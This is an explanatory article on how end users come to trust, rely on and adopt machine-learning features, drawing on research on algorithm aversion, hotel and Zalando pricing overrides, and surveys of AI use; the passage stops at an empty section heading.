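# User trust, explanations and user involvement in the adoption of machine-learning features

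## What does it mean for users to trust and adopt a machine-learning feature?

A machine-learning feature is a function of a software product whose output comes from a model trained on data. Spam filters and product recommendations are familiar examples. Less visible ones estimate a hospital patient's risk of sepsis or pick the engineering team that should handle a bug report. End users are the people who work with the output, as distinct from the product's developers and buyers. They do not always use it as the developers hoped. Some ignore or override it, and others follow it when it is wrong.

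Both problems also occurred with older kinds of automation. Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a review that researchers still use as a standard source of definitions, mentions paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Proposed causes include too little trust for the first kind of failure and too much for the second. The remedies that developers most often try are explanations, better interface design and involving end users in development.

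### How a learned function differs from ordinary software

Ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. If a subscription company wants a list of customers whose contracts end this month, a programmer writes that condition, and the list is right unless the code has a bug. If the company wants a list of customers who are likely to cancel, nobody can write the rule with much confidence. A developer instead collects records of past customers, each with input variables (the data a model uses to predict, such as logins last month or open complaints) and a label that records whether the customer left. A training algorithm then searches for a function that predicts the label from the input variables. Xiong, Buffett and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development*, describe this procedure, called supervised learning, and its assumption that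 the examples are representative of future cases. The finished model gives each current customer a score, such as 0.82, and the tool marks everyone above a cut-off.

The marks will sometimes be wrong even when the tool works as designed. Suppose it marks 100 customers and 70 of them cancel, while another 50 cancel without a mark. Its precision, the share of marked customers who leave, is 70/100, or 70%. Its recall, the share of leavers it marked, is 70/(70 + 50), or about 58%. A lower cut-off catches more leavers but usually causes more false alarms. An account manager may phone 30 contented customers because of these marks, but the false alarms are not a bug that a programmer can fix in the ordinary sense. The manager also can't look up the rule behind a mark, because it consists of fitted numbers that no person wrote and that may not match any reason a person would give.

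The tool's behaviour can also change when nobody has touched the code. In *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning*, a survey of published case studies, Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence (2022) note that a machine-learning product can change through its code, its model or its data. For example, if a competitor cuts its prices, last year's link between logins and cancelling may no longer hold. This is called concept drift, a change in the joint distribution p(X, y) of the model's inputs X and the outcome y. Developers respond by retraining the model on newer data, but this can also cause problems. Paleyes and colleagues cite work by Bansal and others on updates that raise a model's accuracy but break the expectations users had formed of the old version, so that people and model together may do worse than before.

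### Suggesting and acting

When the cancellation tool gives a customer a score of 0.82, it can suggest, by putting the customer on a list for the account manager to handle, or act, by sending the customer a discount offer without asking anyone. Many products do both and use a confidence threshold to switch between them. If the model's confidence is above the threshold, the product acts; if it is below, the product only suggests or stays silent. *Adopting Automated Bug Assignment in Practice* (Borg, Jonsson and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that routes bug reports this way at the telecommunications company Ericsson. Above a configurable threshold, the tool assigns the report to a team by itself. Below it, the tool adds its prediction to the report and a human coordinator chooses the team.

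A wrong suggestion does harm only if someone accepts it, but a wrong automatic action takes effect before anyone notices and often affects a person who never chose to use the tool. A user may therefore accept a feature's suggestions but refuse to let it act on its own, even though their opinion of its quality is the same. Allowing it to act only above a confidence threshold does not remove the risk, because the model can be highly confident when it is wrong.

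### Trust, reliance, adherence and adoption

Trust needs someone who trusts, something trusted, and something at stake. In the example these are the account manager, the list, and an afternoon of phone calls plus the customers who will leave if the manager phones the wrong ones. If the list could not be wrong, or if a wrong list cost the manager nothing, the question of trust would not arise. Borg and colleagues apply the same scheme at Ericsson, where the engineers do the trusting and extra work is at stake. (Their paper prints the labels "truster" and "trustee" the wrong way round in this passage.)

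Researchers disagree about whether trust is an attitude or a willingness. Lee and See define it as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The organisational researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) connects the two by treating willingness as the result of weighing how trustworthy the system seems against the gains and losses a person expects without it. In its example, a driver sincerely praises a navigation system's routes but then takes the usual road to work. A survey question such as "How much do you trust the tool?" captures the attitude, so this driver would give the system a high mark despite not using its route.

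The table sets out four terms that everyday speech runs together, with trust in the sense of willingness.

| Term | Meaning | In the cancellation example |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | A user's willingness to depend on a feature when something is at stake and the feature may be wrong | The manager is ready to plan the week's calls from the list |
| Reliance | What the user does with an output: accept, change or ignore it | The manager phones one marked customer and skips another |
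| Adherence | The share of a tool's recommendations that users follow | The team phones 60 of 100 marked customers, so 60% |
| Adoption | Lasting use by the people for whom the developers built the feature | The team still works from the list a year later |

Each can occur without the others. Lee and See note that operators may trust automation and intend to use it, yet not rely on it because they lack the time to engage it or the effort outweighs the benefit. Users can also report trust before they act on it. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of a tool that helps researchers review literature, 22 of 63 participants rated their trust in the tool's unchecked summaries at 4 or 5 out of 5 after only a short session. The paper states that it does not treat these ratings as evidence that anyone would skip the checking.

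Reliance without trust is, if anything, easier to find. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students who compared human-written and AI-generated answers to electrical engineering problems. The students doubted the AI's accuracy but used it heavily because it was always available and wouldn't judge them for asking. They avoided their teaching assistants, even though they trusted them. One student called AI "terrible at math" but described it as the only option at 2 AM. Eight interviews can show that this pattern exists but not how common it is, and the students' habits were self-reported. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) also cites several earlier studies in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system.

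In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses recorded both trust ratings and decisions from 59 nurses and 9 physicians. Each participant judged 21 fictional patient cases with AI recommendations, 11 of which were deliberately wrong. Participants rated their trust in the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of them (374 of 748). They also rejected 16% of the correct ones. This was a pilot with no real patients, participants risked only points in a game, and a hospital would not buy a system that is wrong more than half the time. Still, the ratings and decisions did not match, even though the same people gave both on the same screen.

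Adherence is the most misleading of the four because it looks like a hard number. If 60 of the 100 marked customers were already on the manager's own list, the team would reach 60% without the tool having influenced a single call. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, criticises simple agreement rates for this reason: they do not show whether the advice changed what the person did. Orders can also inflate adherence. A supervisor who tells the team to phone every marked customer for a six-week trial will get full adherence even from people who think the list is rubbish and stop using it in week seven.

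People can adopt a feature that they trust only in part. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026), 10 of 15 researchers used AI tools but only for low-stakes tasks, and kept the core scientific work for themselves. At Ericsson, one coordinator neither trusted nor distrusted the automatic routing of reports because they did not know that the routing tool assigned reports by itself, although it had been doing so in their own process.

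Each of these quantities should match how good the feature is. Calibrated trust is high where the feature is reliable and low where it is not. Over-reliance means following a feature when it is wrong, as the nurses and physicians did in half of the relevant cases, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) found mostly under-reliance among 223 dermatologists. They classified images of skin lesions as benign or malignant, saw the AI's advice and could then revise their answers. When their first answer was wrong and the advice was right, they switched in only 139 of 1,384 cases, about 10%. When their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer in 86% of cases. The advice improved their accuracy by an average of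 just 1%.

This may not be algorithm aversion, which means preferring human judgement to an algorithm that performs at least as well. The experiment varied whether the advice was correct, not who gave it, so it cannot separate dislike of algorithms from specialists' ordinary confidence in their own judgement.

### Explanation, user experience and user involvement

An explanation is information for a user about why a model produced a particular output. For the marked customer, it might be that logins fell by half last month and a complaint has been open for three weeks. An interpretable model is one simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. An example is a scorecard that adds two points for a month without logins and one for an open complaint, and marks anyone with three. The scorecard needs no separate explanation because the manager can do the sum, while a complex model's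 outputs can be explained afterwards by a separate calculation. Paleyes and colleagues report that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has urged developers to build interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones after the fact. They also describe work on credit risk by Wang and others, who kept a complex method because it beat traditional scorecards and developed their own technique for explaining loan decisions, which the lender QuickBooks Capital put to use.

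User experience covers how a person encounters the feature in daily work, including where the output appears, how it is worded, how many steps the feature takes to use, and whether it fits with the other software on the screen. User involvement means that end users help decide on, build, test or adjust the feature.

### How end users' trust became a deployment issue

In a survey first posted in 2020, Paleyes and colleagues reviewed published reports of machine-learning projects and sorted the difficulties by stage: preparing the data, training the model, verifying it, and putting it into service. They also identified four concerns that could affect every stage: ethics, law, security and end users' trust. Under trust, they discussed involvement, explainability and user experience.

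The survey's main example of user involvement is Sepsis Watch, a hospital project to estimate each patient's risk of developing sepsis. Staff considered earlier attempts at the same prediction failures and expected little of this one. The team contacted front-line clinicians and decision makers early, communicated with them steadily and set clear accountability. It concluded that model interpretability has limits in building trust. The survey also cites research by Bhatt and others in which most stakeholders called explainability a must-have. However, the stakeholders the survey names are executives, machine-learning engineers and regulators, who may want explanations for quite different reasons than the people who work with the output.

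Three cases concern user experience. Most doctors in a study in rural China could not use a diagnostic tool called Brilliant Doctor productively, partly because its design did not account for the clinics' screen sizes and other software. In Atlanta, the developers of Firebird, which ranks buildings for fire inspection, avoided resistance to replacing pen and paper by presenting results in the form that fire officers found most useful. The team behind EMBERS, a system that forecasts events such as protests, noticed that some users wanted forecasts of nearly every possible event, which they would filter later, while others wanted a few reliable forecasts on one area. The team built the interface to support both.

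These are mostly accounts of what project teams believed had helped, with no comparable group of users who went without it. The heading is also loose. The doctors in rural China could not work with their tool, which is different from not trusting it. The survey describes convincing users to trust such products, a goal that makes sense only where the product deserves trust. It does not rank the difficulties by severity.

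Borg and colleagues checked the survey's list of issues against their experience at Ericsson, which gives something like a ranking for one company. They found no issues of ethics, law or security, and no major obstacles in data, training or verification, though choosing the model and the evaluation measures took considerable effort. Monitoring and updating caused difficulty. They called end users' trust "vital", including all three issues listed under it. Three of the five authors worked at Ericsson, and the tool was internal and ran on the company's own, mostly well-structured data. A firm that sells to outside customers and has to obtain their data first could well rank the issues differently.

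## Does distrust keep people from using machine-learning features?

In recent surveys, use of AI tools has not stalled as trust has fallen, and there is little evidence that people who leave a tool alone mostly do so out of distrust. These findings cast doubt on a common assumption among developers and managers that people do not use what they do not trust, and that a neglected feature therefore needs explanations or reassurance. Borg and colleagues are among many who call end users' trust vital. The surveys mostly concern general AI tools such as chatbots, though. For features inside a company's own software, usage records are better evidence than people's answers.

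### Use rose while trust fell

For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The researchers work at the University of Melbourne, and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG paid for part of the research. Of respondents, 66% said they used AI tools regularly, while 54% were wary of trusting AI systems. Among employees, 58% regularly used AI at work and 53% were willing to trust it there. Regular use included using a tool every few months, and only 31% of employees used one weekly or daily.

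Software developers have adopted AI tools faster. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys them every year, and its *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 44% used AI tools in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. Nearly 50,000 developers took part in the 2025 survey, and the technology news site The Decoder reported its trust figures.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
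|---|---|---|---|
| Employees who use AI at work at all, 17 countries | 54% (2022) | 67% (2024) | Gillespie and colleagues |
| People willing to rely on AI systems, same countries | 52% (2022) | 43% (2024) | Gillespie and colleagues |
| Developers who use AI tools | 62% (2024) | 79% (2025) | Stack Overflow |
| Developers who trust the accuracy of AI output | 43% (2024) | 33% (2025) | The Decoder |

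The trust rows compare different people, because Gillespie and colleagues drew new samples each year. They show that trust fell while use rose across whole populations, not that particular people lost trust and kept using AI. The general trust questions also covered more than the tools people use. Each respondent answered about one of four randomly assigned subjects: generative AI, AI in health care, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general. Someone could use an AI assistant every day and also distrust software that screens job applicants, without contradiction. The workplace question avoids this problem, and the drop there was smaller, from an average of 4.5 to 4.3 on a seven-point scale. The drop was much steeper in Japan, where the share of employees who trusted AI at work fell from 43% to 27%. Employees' use rose in all 17 countries, including Japan.

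Part of the drop in developers' reported trust may come from the questionnaire. In 2025 Stack Overflow added a neutral answer to the trust question, which drew responses away from the others. It changed the question again in 2026, when 14,304 developers answered it. Stack Overflow (2026) reports that 48% trust AI output when they can easily verify it, 16% trust it for many tasks but not for important decisions, 16% for low-risk tasks only, and 7% for many tasks including important decisions. Another 12% do not trust it for most work. The first four groups add up to 87%, which the site calls a huge increase on 31% the year before, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the older question asked how much developers trusted the output and the new one asks under what conditions. A developer who trusts only what they can check could easily have answered "neutral" in 2025. Our World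 in Data adds that the respondents are not a random sample of developers, since frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey.

Even with a generous allowance for wording, these figures give no sign that low trust stopped the spread of AI tools. National trends cannot rule out that use would have risen faster if trust had held up. Testing whether people with more trust use a tool more requires comparing individuals.

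### What acceptance research measures

Acceptance research makes that comparison with questionnaires. Its best-known theory is the technology acceptance model, which the information-systems researcher Fred Davis developed in the 1980s. According to the model, people intend to use a tool if they find it useful and easy to use, and that intention leads to use. Later versions add trust. Respondents rate statements about each of these factors on a scale, and the researchers calculate how strongly the ratings correlate.

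In a typical recent study, *Understanding Trust in GenAI* (2026), Bilal, Öörni and Mezei recruited 262 students and young adults through social media and university study groups, and showed them an academic task with an AI-written answer and a short explanation. Participants imagined that they had used the system for their own work, then rated it. Trust correlated with the intention to use such tools at r = 0.40 on a scale from −1 to 1, which means the two measures shared 16% of their variation (0.40 squared). Ratings of reliability (r = 0.60) and of the explanation's quality (r = 0.64) correlated more strongly with intention. One convenience sample cannot establish the general size of the link between trust and intention. The measures also overlap, since one of the trust statements was that generative AI "provides reliable output", which is hard to distinguish from the separate reliability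 rating.

The link is about as strong in the far larger Melbourne sample, where employees' trust in AI at work correlated with how often they used it at r = 0.46. But trust added almost nothing once Gillespie and colleagues held other differences between employees constant. In their statistical model of use at work, the coefficient for trust was 0.05, compared with 0.46 for AI literacy, which combines knowledge, training and people's confidence in their ability to use AI, and 0.23 for an employer's support for AI. One interpretation is that employees who know how to use the tools both use them more and trust them more, and that trust by itself has little effect on use.

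That conclusion may be too strong. People who trust a tool at first try it more often, and they get better at it with practice. Some of the effect attributed to literacy in the model would then be due to trust. A one-time survey cannot show whether trust or literacy came first.

Intention and self-report have other weaknesses as evidence of adoption. Each person rates trust and intention at the same time, so a good mood or a general liking for technology can raise both ratings and create a correlation even if neither affects the other. Bilal and colleagues checked for this and judged the problem limited. People also state an intention before they have dealt with a slow login, an extra screen or a colleague who does the work the old way. Intention at one moment is weak evidence of use a year later, and the study of 262 people did not observe use. Even the Melbourne figures on use depend on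 what employees remember and are willing to admit.

### What non-users say

A simpler approach is to ask people who don't use a tool why they don't. In the Melbourne survey, 27% of employees never intentionally used AI at work. Of these, 58% said that AI tools were not helpful, required or used for their work, 19% preferred to work without them, 14% did not know how to use them, 14% were not allowed to, 12% lacked access or did not want to pay, and 12% did not trust them. The shares add up to more than 100%, so respondents could apparently choose several reasons. In several rich countries, including the United States, Australia and Sweden, 15–20% named distrust, making it one of the top three reasons there.

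Distrust is probably somewhat more common than 12%. An employee who has seen a chatbot invent a figure may well tick "not helpful", and "I prefer to work without AI" can cover doubts about quality as well as habit. But the most common answer should often be taken at face value. A roofer or a bus driver may have no use for a chatbot, and explaining its outputs would not change that. The same applies to a machine-learning feature that predicts something its users already know, or predicts it too late for them to act on it.

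### What hotel managers did with recommended prices

Usage records show reasons that people may not report or even notice. *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) analysed almost 6 million daily observations of room prices from nine hotels, mostly small family businesses with about 50 rooms. The hotels pay a revenue-management company whose algorithm recommends a price for each room type and arrival date. Managers see the recommended price next to the current one. They can accept it with one click, but to set a different price they have to open another screen and type it in.

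The algorithm changed its recommendation for a given room and date about once every 7 days, but managers changed the price only about once every 35 days. When they did, they copied the recommendation exactly in about 85% of cases, or 67% if the count includes rooms whose price had already drifted from the recommendation. Their adherence was therefore high as a share of the price changes they made but low as a share of all recommendations, most of which they did not act on.

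Distrust explains this poorly. When the recommended price had moved by more than 10%, managers copied it in 95% of their updates, though managers who doubted the algorithm should have been most reluctant to follow its largest changes. The chance that they updated the price on a given day also rose, from below 1% when the recommendation had not changed since their last update to above 11% when it had moved by more than 10%.

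Effort explains managers' behavior better than distrust does. Garcia and colleagues write the hotel's profit as Π = Π₀ − η(p − p*)², where p is the price charged, p* is the best price, Π₀ is the profit at that best price, and η sets how fast profit falls as the price moves away from p*. Because the distance is squared, a price 10% away from the best price loses four times as much profit as one 5% away, so a busy manager can sensibly ignore small errors and attend to large ones. The model represents the effort of looking at the room and clicking "accept" as c₁, and the further effort of working out one's own price as c₂. A manager who is short of time tends to make only the first effort, which is why most updates copy the recommended price.

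The data do show some doubt among managers. When they typed in their own price, they moved it by only about 0.7% for every 1% that the recommendation had moved. Garcia and colleagues infer that managers expect the algorithm to exaggerate, and they estimate that it does, by about 20%. The company has a motive to exaggerate because it uses its customers' revenue gains in its marketing and wants frequent price changes, while the manager bears the effort of making them. An exaggerated recommendation is more likely to get the manager's attention. The researchers estimated this conflict of interest from prices and bookings, without access to the algorithm itself. If they are right, managers discounted the recommendations by about the right amount, and persuading them to trust the numbers more would have led to worse prices.

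The effort costs the hotels money. By the same model, the managers' decisions cut the expected loss from wrong prices by only 1–2% compared with never changing prices. Letting the algorithm set prices directly would cut it by 4–36%, depending on the hotel, and about 80% of that gain would come from changing prices more often. No hotel tried this, so the gain is simulated. The nine hotels had all used the service for a long time, so the data leave out any hotel that distrusted the recommendations enough to cancel.

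### What happened when Zalando blocked its managers' overrides

At the online fashion retailer Zalando, an algorithm sets prices by choosing a weekly discount of 0–70% for each product in each country. Category managers, who specialize in part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, can override it with a deeper discount. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports that overrides accounted for about 7% of daily prices but 15% of revenue. Three of the four authors worked at Zalando.

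In interviews, category managers confirmed that they distrusted the algorithm at times, partly because they could not see how it reached a price. They also had other reasons for overriding it. They knew about fashion trends that had not yet reached the sales data, and because they handled so many products, they set one discount for all countries, even where demand differed. Some may also have overrated their own judgement. Managers should override the algorithm when they have better information, but not when they are overconfident.

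The company ran two experiments to find out how good the overrides were. The first covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries for 15 days. The researchers used a forecast of profit margins to rank the overrides, then blocked the bottom half for a randomly chosen group of products without the managers' knowledge. Blocking raised prices by 30%, cut revenue by 60% and raised profit by 237%. The percentage increase in profit was so large partly because profit was small to begin with, as some of these products were selling at a loss with the overrides in place.

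The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days, and this time the researchers blocked every override in the treatment group. On the products that managers had wanted to discount, revenue fell by 38%, and profit showed no statistically significant change overall. Blocking the overrides that the forecast ranked in the upper half reduced profit, while blocking those in the lower half appeared to raise it, though the increase was not statistically significant.

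A manager who trusted the algorithm completely would never override it, so the second experiment shows roughly the effect of complete trust, which would have been less revenue on these products and no detectable gain in profit. Zalando had more to gain from stopping the worst overrides than from persuading its managers to stop overriding altogether. The experiments measure the value of the overrides, but only the interviews provide evidence of how many came from distrust.

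The two companies have opposite defaults. In the hotels the old price stays unless a manager acts, while at Zalando the algorithm's price takes effect unless a manager acts. In both, people mostly left the default alone. The firms differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but the higher share of recommended prices that took effect at Zalando probably doesn't mean that its managers trusted their algorithm far more than the hoteliers did. Workload also seems to have mattered at Zara, where managers often ignored recommended prices. Garcia and colleagues cite research there that links adherence to the number of prices a manager had to set.

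### When trust decides use, and when it does not

People can also use a tool because they feel they have to. In the Melbourne survey, 48% of employees worried about being left behind if they did not use AI at work. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (Bastos and Ribeiro, 2026), based on interviews with 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil, describes AI use for this group as close to compulsory, because deadlines in some teams already assume it. High use under such pressure is weak evidence of trust. So is the use of a feature that runs automatically, like the routing of bug reports at Ericsson, because engineers get the reports even if they think little of the routing.

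When people are free to choose whether to use a tool, their choice depends largely on whether they can check its output. All 13 of the Brazilian developers used AI, but they chose the tasks for it mainly by whether they could judge the result, not by deadline or difficulty. One said, "I only use AI for things I already know how to do". In the much larger 2026 survey, developers' most common answer was likewise that they trust output they can easily verify. This is hardly trust in the tool, since a developer who tests every piece of generated code is relying on the tests. When output is easy to check, a tool can become popular even with people who think it is often wrong, provided that checking takes less time than doing the work by hand.

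The harm a mistake could do also matters. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 73% of developers who use coding assistants or agents do so every day. Asked what they use AI for, 67% named writing code in areas they know well, but only 20% named deploying, running or repairing live systems, where an error reaches customers at once. Caution is one possible reason for the difference and fits with the 7% who trust AI with important decisions, though employers may also forbid some use on live systems, and the tools may be less helpful there.

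Trust is most likely to determine whether people use a feature when they are free to refuse it, a mistake could do serious harm, and nobody can check the output before acting on it. A nurse with a sepsis alert is close to this case, since the patient may look well and waiting for proof defeats the purpose. An account manager with a list of customers who may cancel is further from it, because a wasted phone call does little harm and the manager can learn within weeks whether the list is any good. If the manager ignores the list, more likely reasons than distrust are that it contains nothing new or takes too long to open.

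Even where more trust would increase use, it tends to come with less careful use. In the Melbourne survey, employees who trusted AI more were less likely to check its output and consider its limits (coefficient −0.24, controlling for literacy and employer support). Trust was much more weakly linked to how often people used AI than to how carefully they used it.

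## What makes users' trust in a feature rise or fall?

When users can't check an output before acting on it, they judge the feature by other signs, such as its past results, its reputation and how it feels to work with. Lee and See describe three ways such signs change trust: feeling, when the automation meets or breaks a person's expectations; analysis, when the person weighs evidence of how well it works; and analogy, when the person relies on what others say or on experience with similar tools.

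### Feeling, analysis and analogy

All three can affect an account manager who works from a list of customers likely to cancel. Suppose the manager phones a customer on the list who signed a three-year renewal the day before. The manager feels foolish and has less goodwill toward the list the next morning. The list is as accurate as before, but the call broke an expectation the manager had probably never put into words.

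A manager can test a list of customers marked as likely to leave by counting how many do. If 70 of 100 marked customers leave, compared with 40 of the 100 the team would have picked without the list, the manager has good reason to trust the list more. The count is harder to interpret if the team phones marked customers, because one who stays may have been a false alarm or may have stayed because of the call.

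Analogy affects trust when a colleague in another region calls the list useless, or when the manager remembers how bad the company's last forecasting tool was. Lee and See cite an experiment by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller in which false alarms made people respond more slowly to warnings, but hearsay that false alarms were rarer than they really were counteracted the effect. Hearsay can therefore push trust above what a tool deserves. Developers can also use other people's opinions honestly, by telling users how many others found the algorithm useful. In *Interaction Context is Key*, a review of remedies for algorithm aversion, Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025) count this among the most promising, though they want further tests of it.

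Lee and See consider feeling the strongest of the three influences on trust and argue that it affects analysis more than analysis affects it. Part of their evidence comes from a gambling experiment in which people began to avoid risky options before they consciously recognised the risk. The experiment concerns decision-making in general, so applying it to software is an inference.

### What happens after people see an algorithm err

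Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested how seeing an algorithm's mistakes affects people's willingness to use it. In the first of five experiments, 361 people played admissions officers and predicted how well past business students had done, as a percentile of their class. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the true results, another saw a statistical model's forecasts and the true results, a third did both, and the fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether to use their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students. They earned a $1 bonus for each chosen forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

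Using the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts, but those who had seen it perform chose it significantly less often than those who had not. Three more experiments that varied what people saw gave the same result. Two of these used a different task, ranking US states by airline passengers, in which people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across all five experiments, 741 people saw both the model and a human forecaster perform. Although 83% of them saw the model do better, the group was still among the least likely to choose it.

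In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among participants who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's. The lower figure was about level with participants' confidence in themselves, which barely changed when they saw their own larger errors. Most people who were equally confident in both chose the human. Seeing the model's mistakes could therefore lead people to reject it even though they did not conclude that it was worse than they were.

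The experiments were artificial in some respects. Participants had no experience of the task, little money was at stake, and they had to rely on a single forecaster for all cases, whereas users of a real feature can usually follow it on some cases and ignore it on others. This all-or-nothing choice may have exaggerated the aversion, since *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output even slightly. Participants were also more willing to bet on the model against another person than against themselves, and Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion may be stronger among people whose judgement the algorithm threatens to replace.

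### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked whether people give more weight to advice from an algorithm or from other people. In one experiment, 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. All of them received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off the true weight. The researchers told some that it came from an algorithm and the others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. They measured the effect as

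weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Logg and colleagues found that people guessing a weight relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. On average, these people moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice, compared with 30% for the others. For example, someone who first guessed 183 pounds and was advised 163 would move 45% of the way by changing their guess to 174. The preference for algorithmic advice also appeared when people forecast songs' chart ranks and guessed how attractive one stranger would find another. Researchers in the field whom Logg and colleagues asked to predict the result of the attraction experiment expected the opposite.

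Participants' preference for algorithmic advice weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. It also weakened with expertise. In a separate experiment, national security professionals who regularly make forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and this made them less accurate.

The two sets of experiments are compatible. Logg and colleagues point out that in Dietvorst's control groups, which had not seen the model err, people chose the algorithm more often than the human. Many people seem to start with a favourable view of algorithms and lose it when they see mistakes, especially if the alternative is their own judgement. Lee and See cite a similar result for a car navigation aid. Its errors reduced drivers' trust more in a familiar city, where they were more confident of finding the way themselves. Many people who use features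 at work are also confident in their own judgement. The dermatologists who rarely switched to the AI's correct advice were experts comparing it with an answer they had already given.

### What reviews conclude about aversion and appreciation

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combined 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. Coders rated how capable AI seemed in each study's setting and how much the task called for treating people as individuals. On average, people preferred AI only where it seemed more capable than humans and the task didn't call for individual treatment, as in forecasting a product's sales. Otherwise they preferred humans. According to MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), patients often want a human doctor to look for skin cancer even if an AI is more accurate, because they feel that their circumstances are unique. Across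 the 163 studies, people were also more favourable to AI when the study measured attitudes rather than behaviour, so a survey may overstate how readily users will rely on a feature.

Dietvorst's result fits this pattern, since visible errors make an algorithm seem less capable. But the coders rated whole settings, so their ratings can't show what any one participant thought.

Another review, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), analysed 440 results from 76,142 participants and found a small average aversion to AI (d = −0.21, about a fifth of a standard deviation). If ratings are normally distributed, a randomly chosen rating of the human option would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the AI option about 56% of the time. The review concludes that resistance to AI depends strongly on context, is changing rapidly and often reflects how researchers study it. According to the project's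 online repository, the effects shrink as experiments become more realistic.

A small average preference can also hide strong opinions on both sides. In the experiments that *In Praise of Computation* reports, people divided about equally between a human and an algorithm across a range of settings. Many moved towards the algorithm when they learned something about it, but many others did not. Developers therefore have little reason to assume that users dislike algorithms as such, and more reason to worry about the errors users will see.

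### Why several similar errors in one week do so much harm

Laboratory sessions like Dietvorst's last minutes, but people may use a feature at work every day for years, and the timing of its errors then matters. Lee and See draw on studies of people running simulated industrial plants, whose trust fell most right after a fault and recovered gradually. An equation of this kind accounted for 60–86% of the variation in how much the operators relied on the automation. In a simplified version, each error takes an amount d off trust, and the loss then fades with time t as

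loss = d × e^(−t/τ)

where τ, the time constant, sets how slowly a person gets over it.

Suppose each error lowers trust by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and that loss halves every two weeks. After errors on five consecutive days, trust is down about 45 points. If the same five errors are spread evenly over a year, trust is never down more than about 10 points, because each loss has almost disappeared before the next error. These numbers are invented, and real losses may not simply add up, but clustered errors would still lower trust more under most reasonable assumptions.

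A large fall in trust can become permanent, because people who stop relying on a feature may stop seeing its correct outputs. Lee and See note that this problem is worse for automation that acts than for automation that provides information. If engineers switch off the automatic routing of bug reports, they no longer see where the tool would have sent each report. If the tool instead keeps adding suggestions to the reports, they can see when it improves.

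Several errors in a row can also make users doubt a tool's overall accuracy. If a tool is right 85% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that five given outputs are all wrong is 0.15⁵, or about 1 in 13,000. But a model's errors are often not independent. When a new kind of case resembles nothing in the training data, the model may get every such case wrong in the same way. An engineer told Borg and colleagues that a batch of similar reports, all misrouted to the same place within days, made people ask why Ericsson had the tool at all. Such a batch may hardly change the tool's accuracy over the year, but the team that receives it sees far more errors that week than other teams do.

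Errors that resemble each other can also help users who know about the pattern. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large but constant one, and that people relied on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. Faults in one automatic controller also did not reduce trust in other, independent controllers. Engineers who know that a tool misroutes reports about one new product can check only those reports. Developers who tell users about such a weakness, or switch off automatic action for those cases, can limit the loss of trust to the unreliable part of the feature.

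Errors in the first weeks after launch are especially damaging to trust. Lee and See report that people who first encounter automation when it is unreliable trust it less even after it improves. They found no general minimum level of reliability, since estimates of the level below which trust collapses range from 60% to 90%.

### Errors that a person would never make

Lee and See also conclude that the worst things an automated system does tend to determine how much people trust it, and that a mismatch with people's expectations can reduce trust even when the system performs well. This helps explain why calling the customer who had just renewed does more harm than calling a contented customer who had shown every sign of leaving. Both calls are false alarms and count equally in the tool's precision, but only the first is a mistake that nobody who knew the customer would have made.

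People judge competence by absurd mistakes, which works fairly well with colleagues. An employee who overlooks a signed contract is probably careless about other things too. But a model may make the same mistake only because it lacks one input variable, for instance because the contract database updates once a month, and be very good at everything else. In that case the user loses more trust than the error justifies. An absurd output can also be the first sign that a model has learned an accidental pattern, and then it is sensible to doubt its other outputs as well. Dietvorst's experiments involved ordinary forecasting misses, so they don't show how much more trust users lose after an absurd error.

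### What people in different roles need

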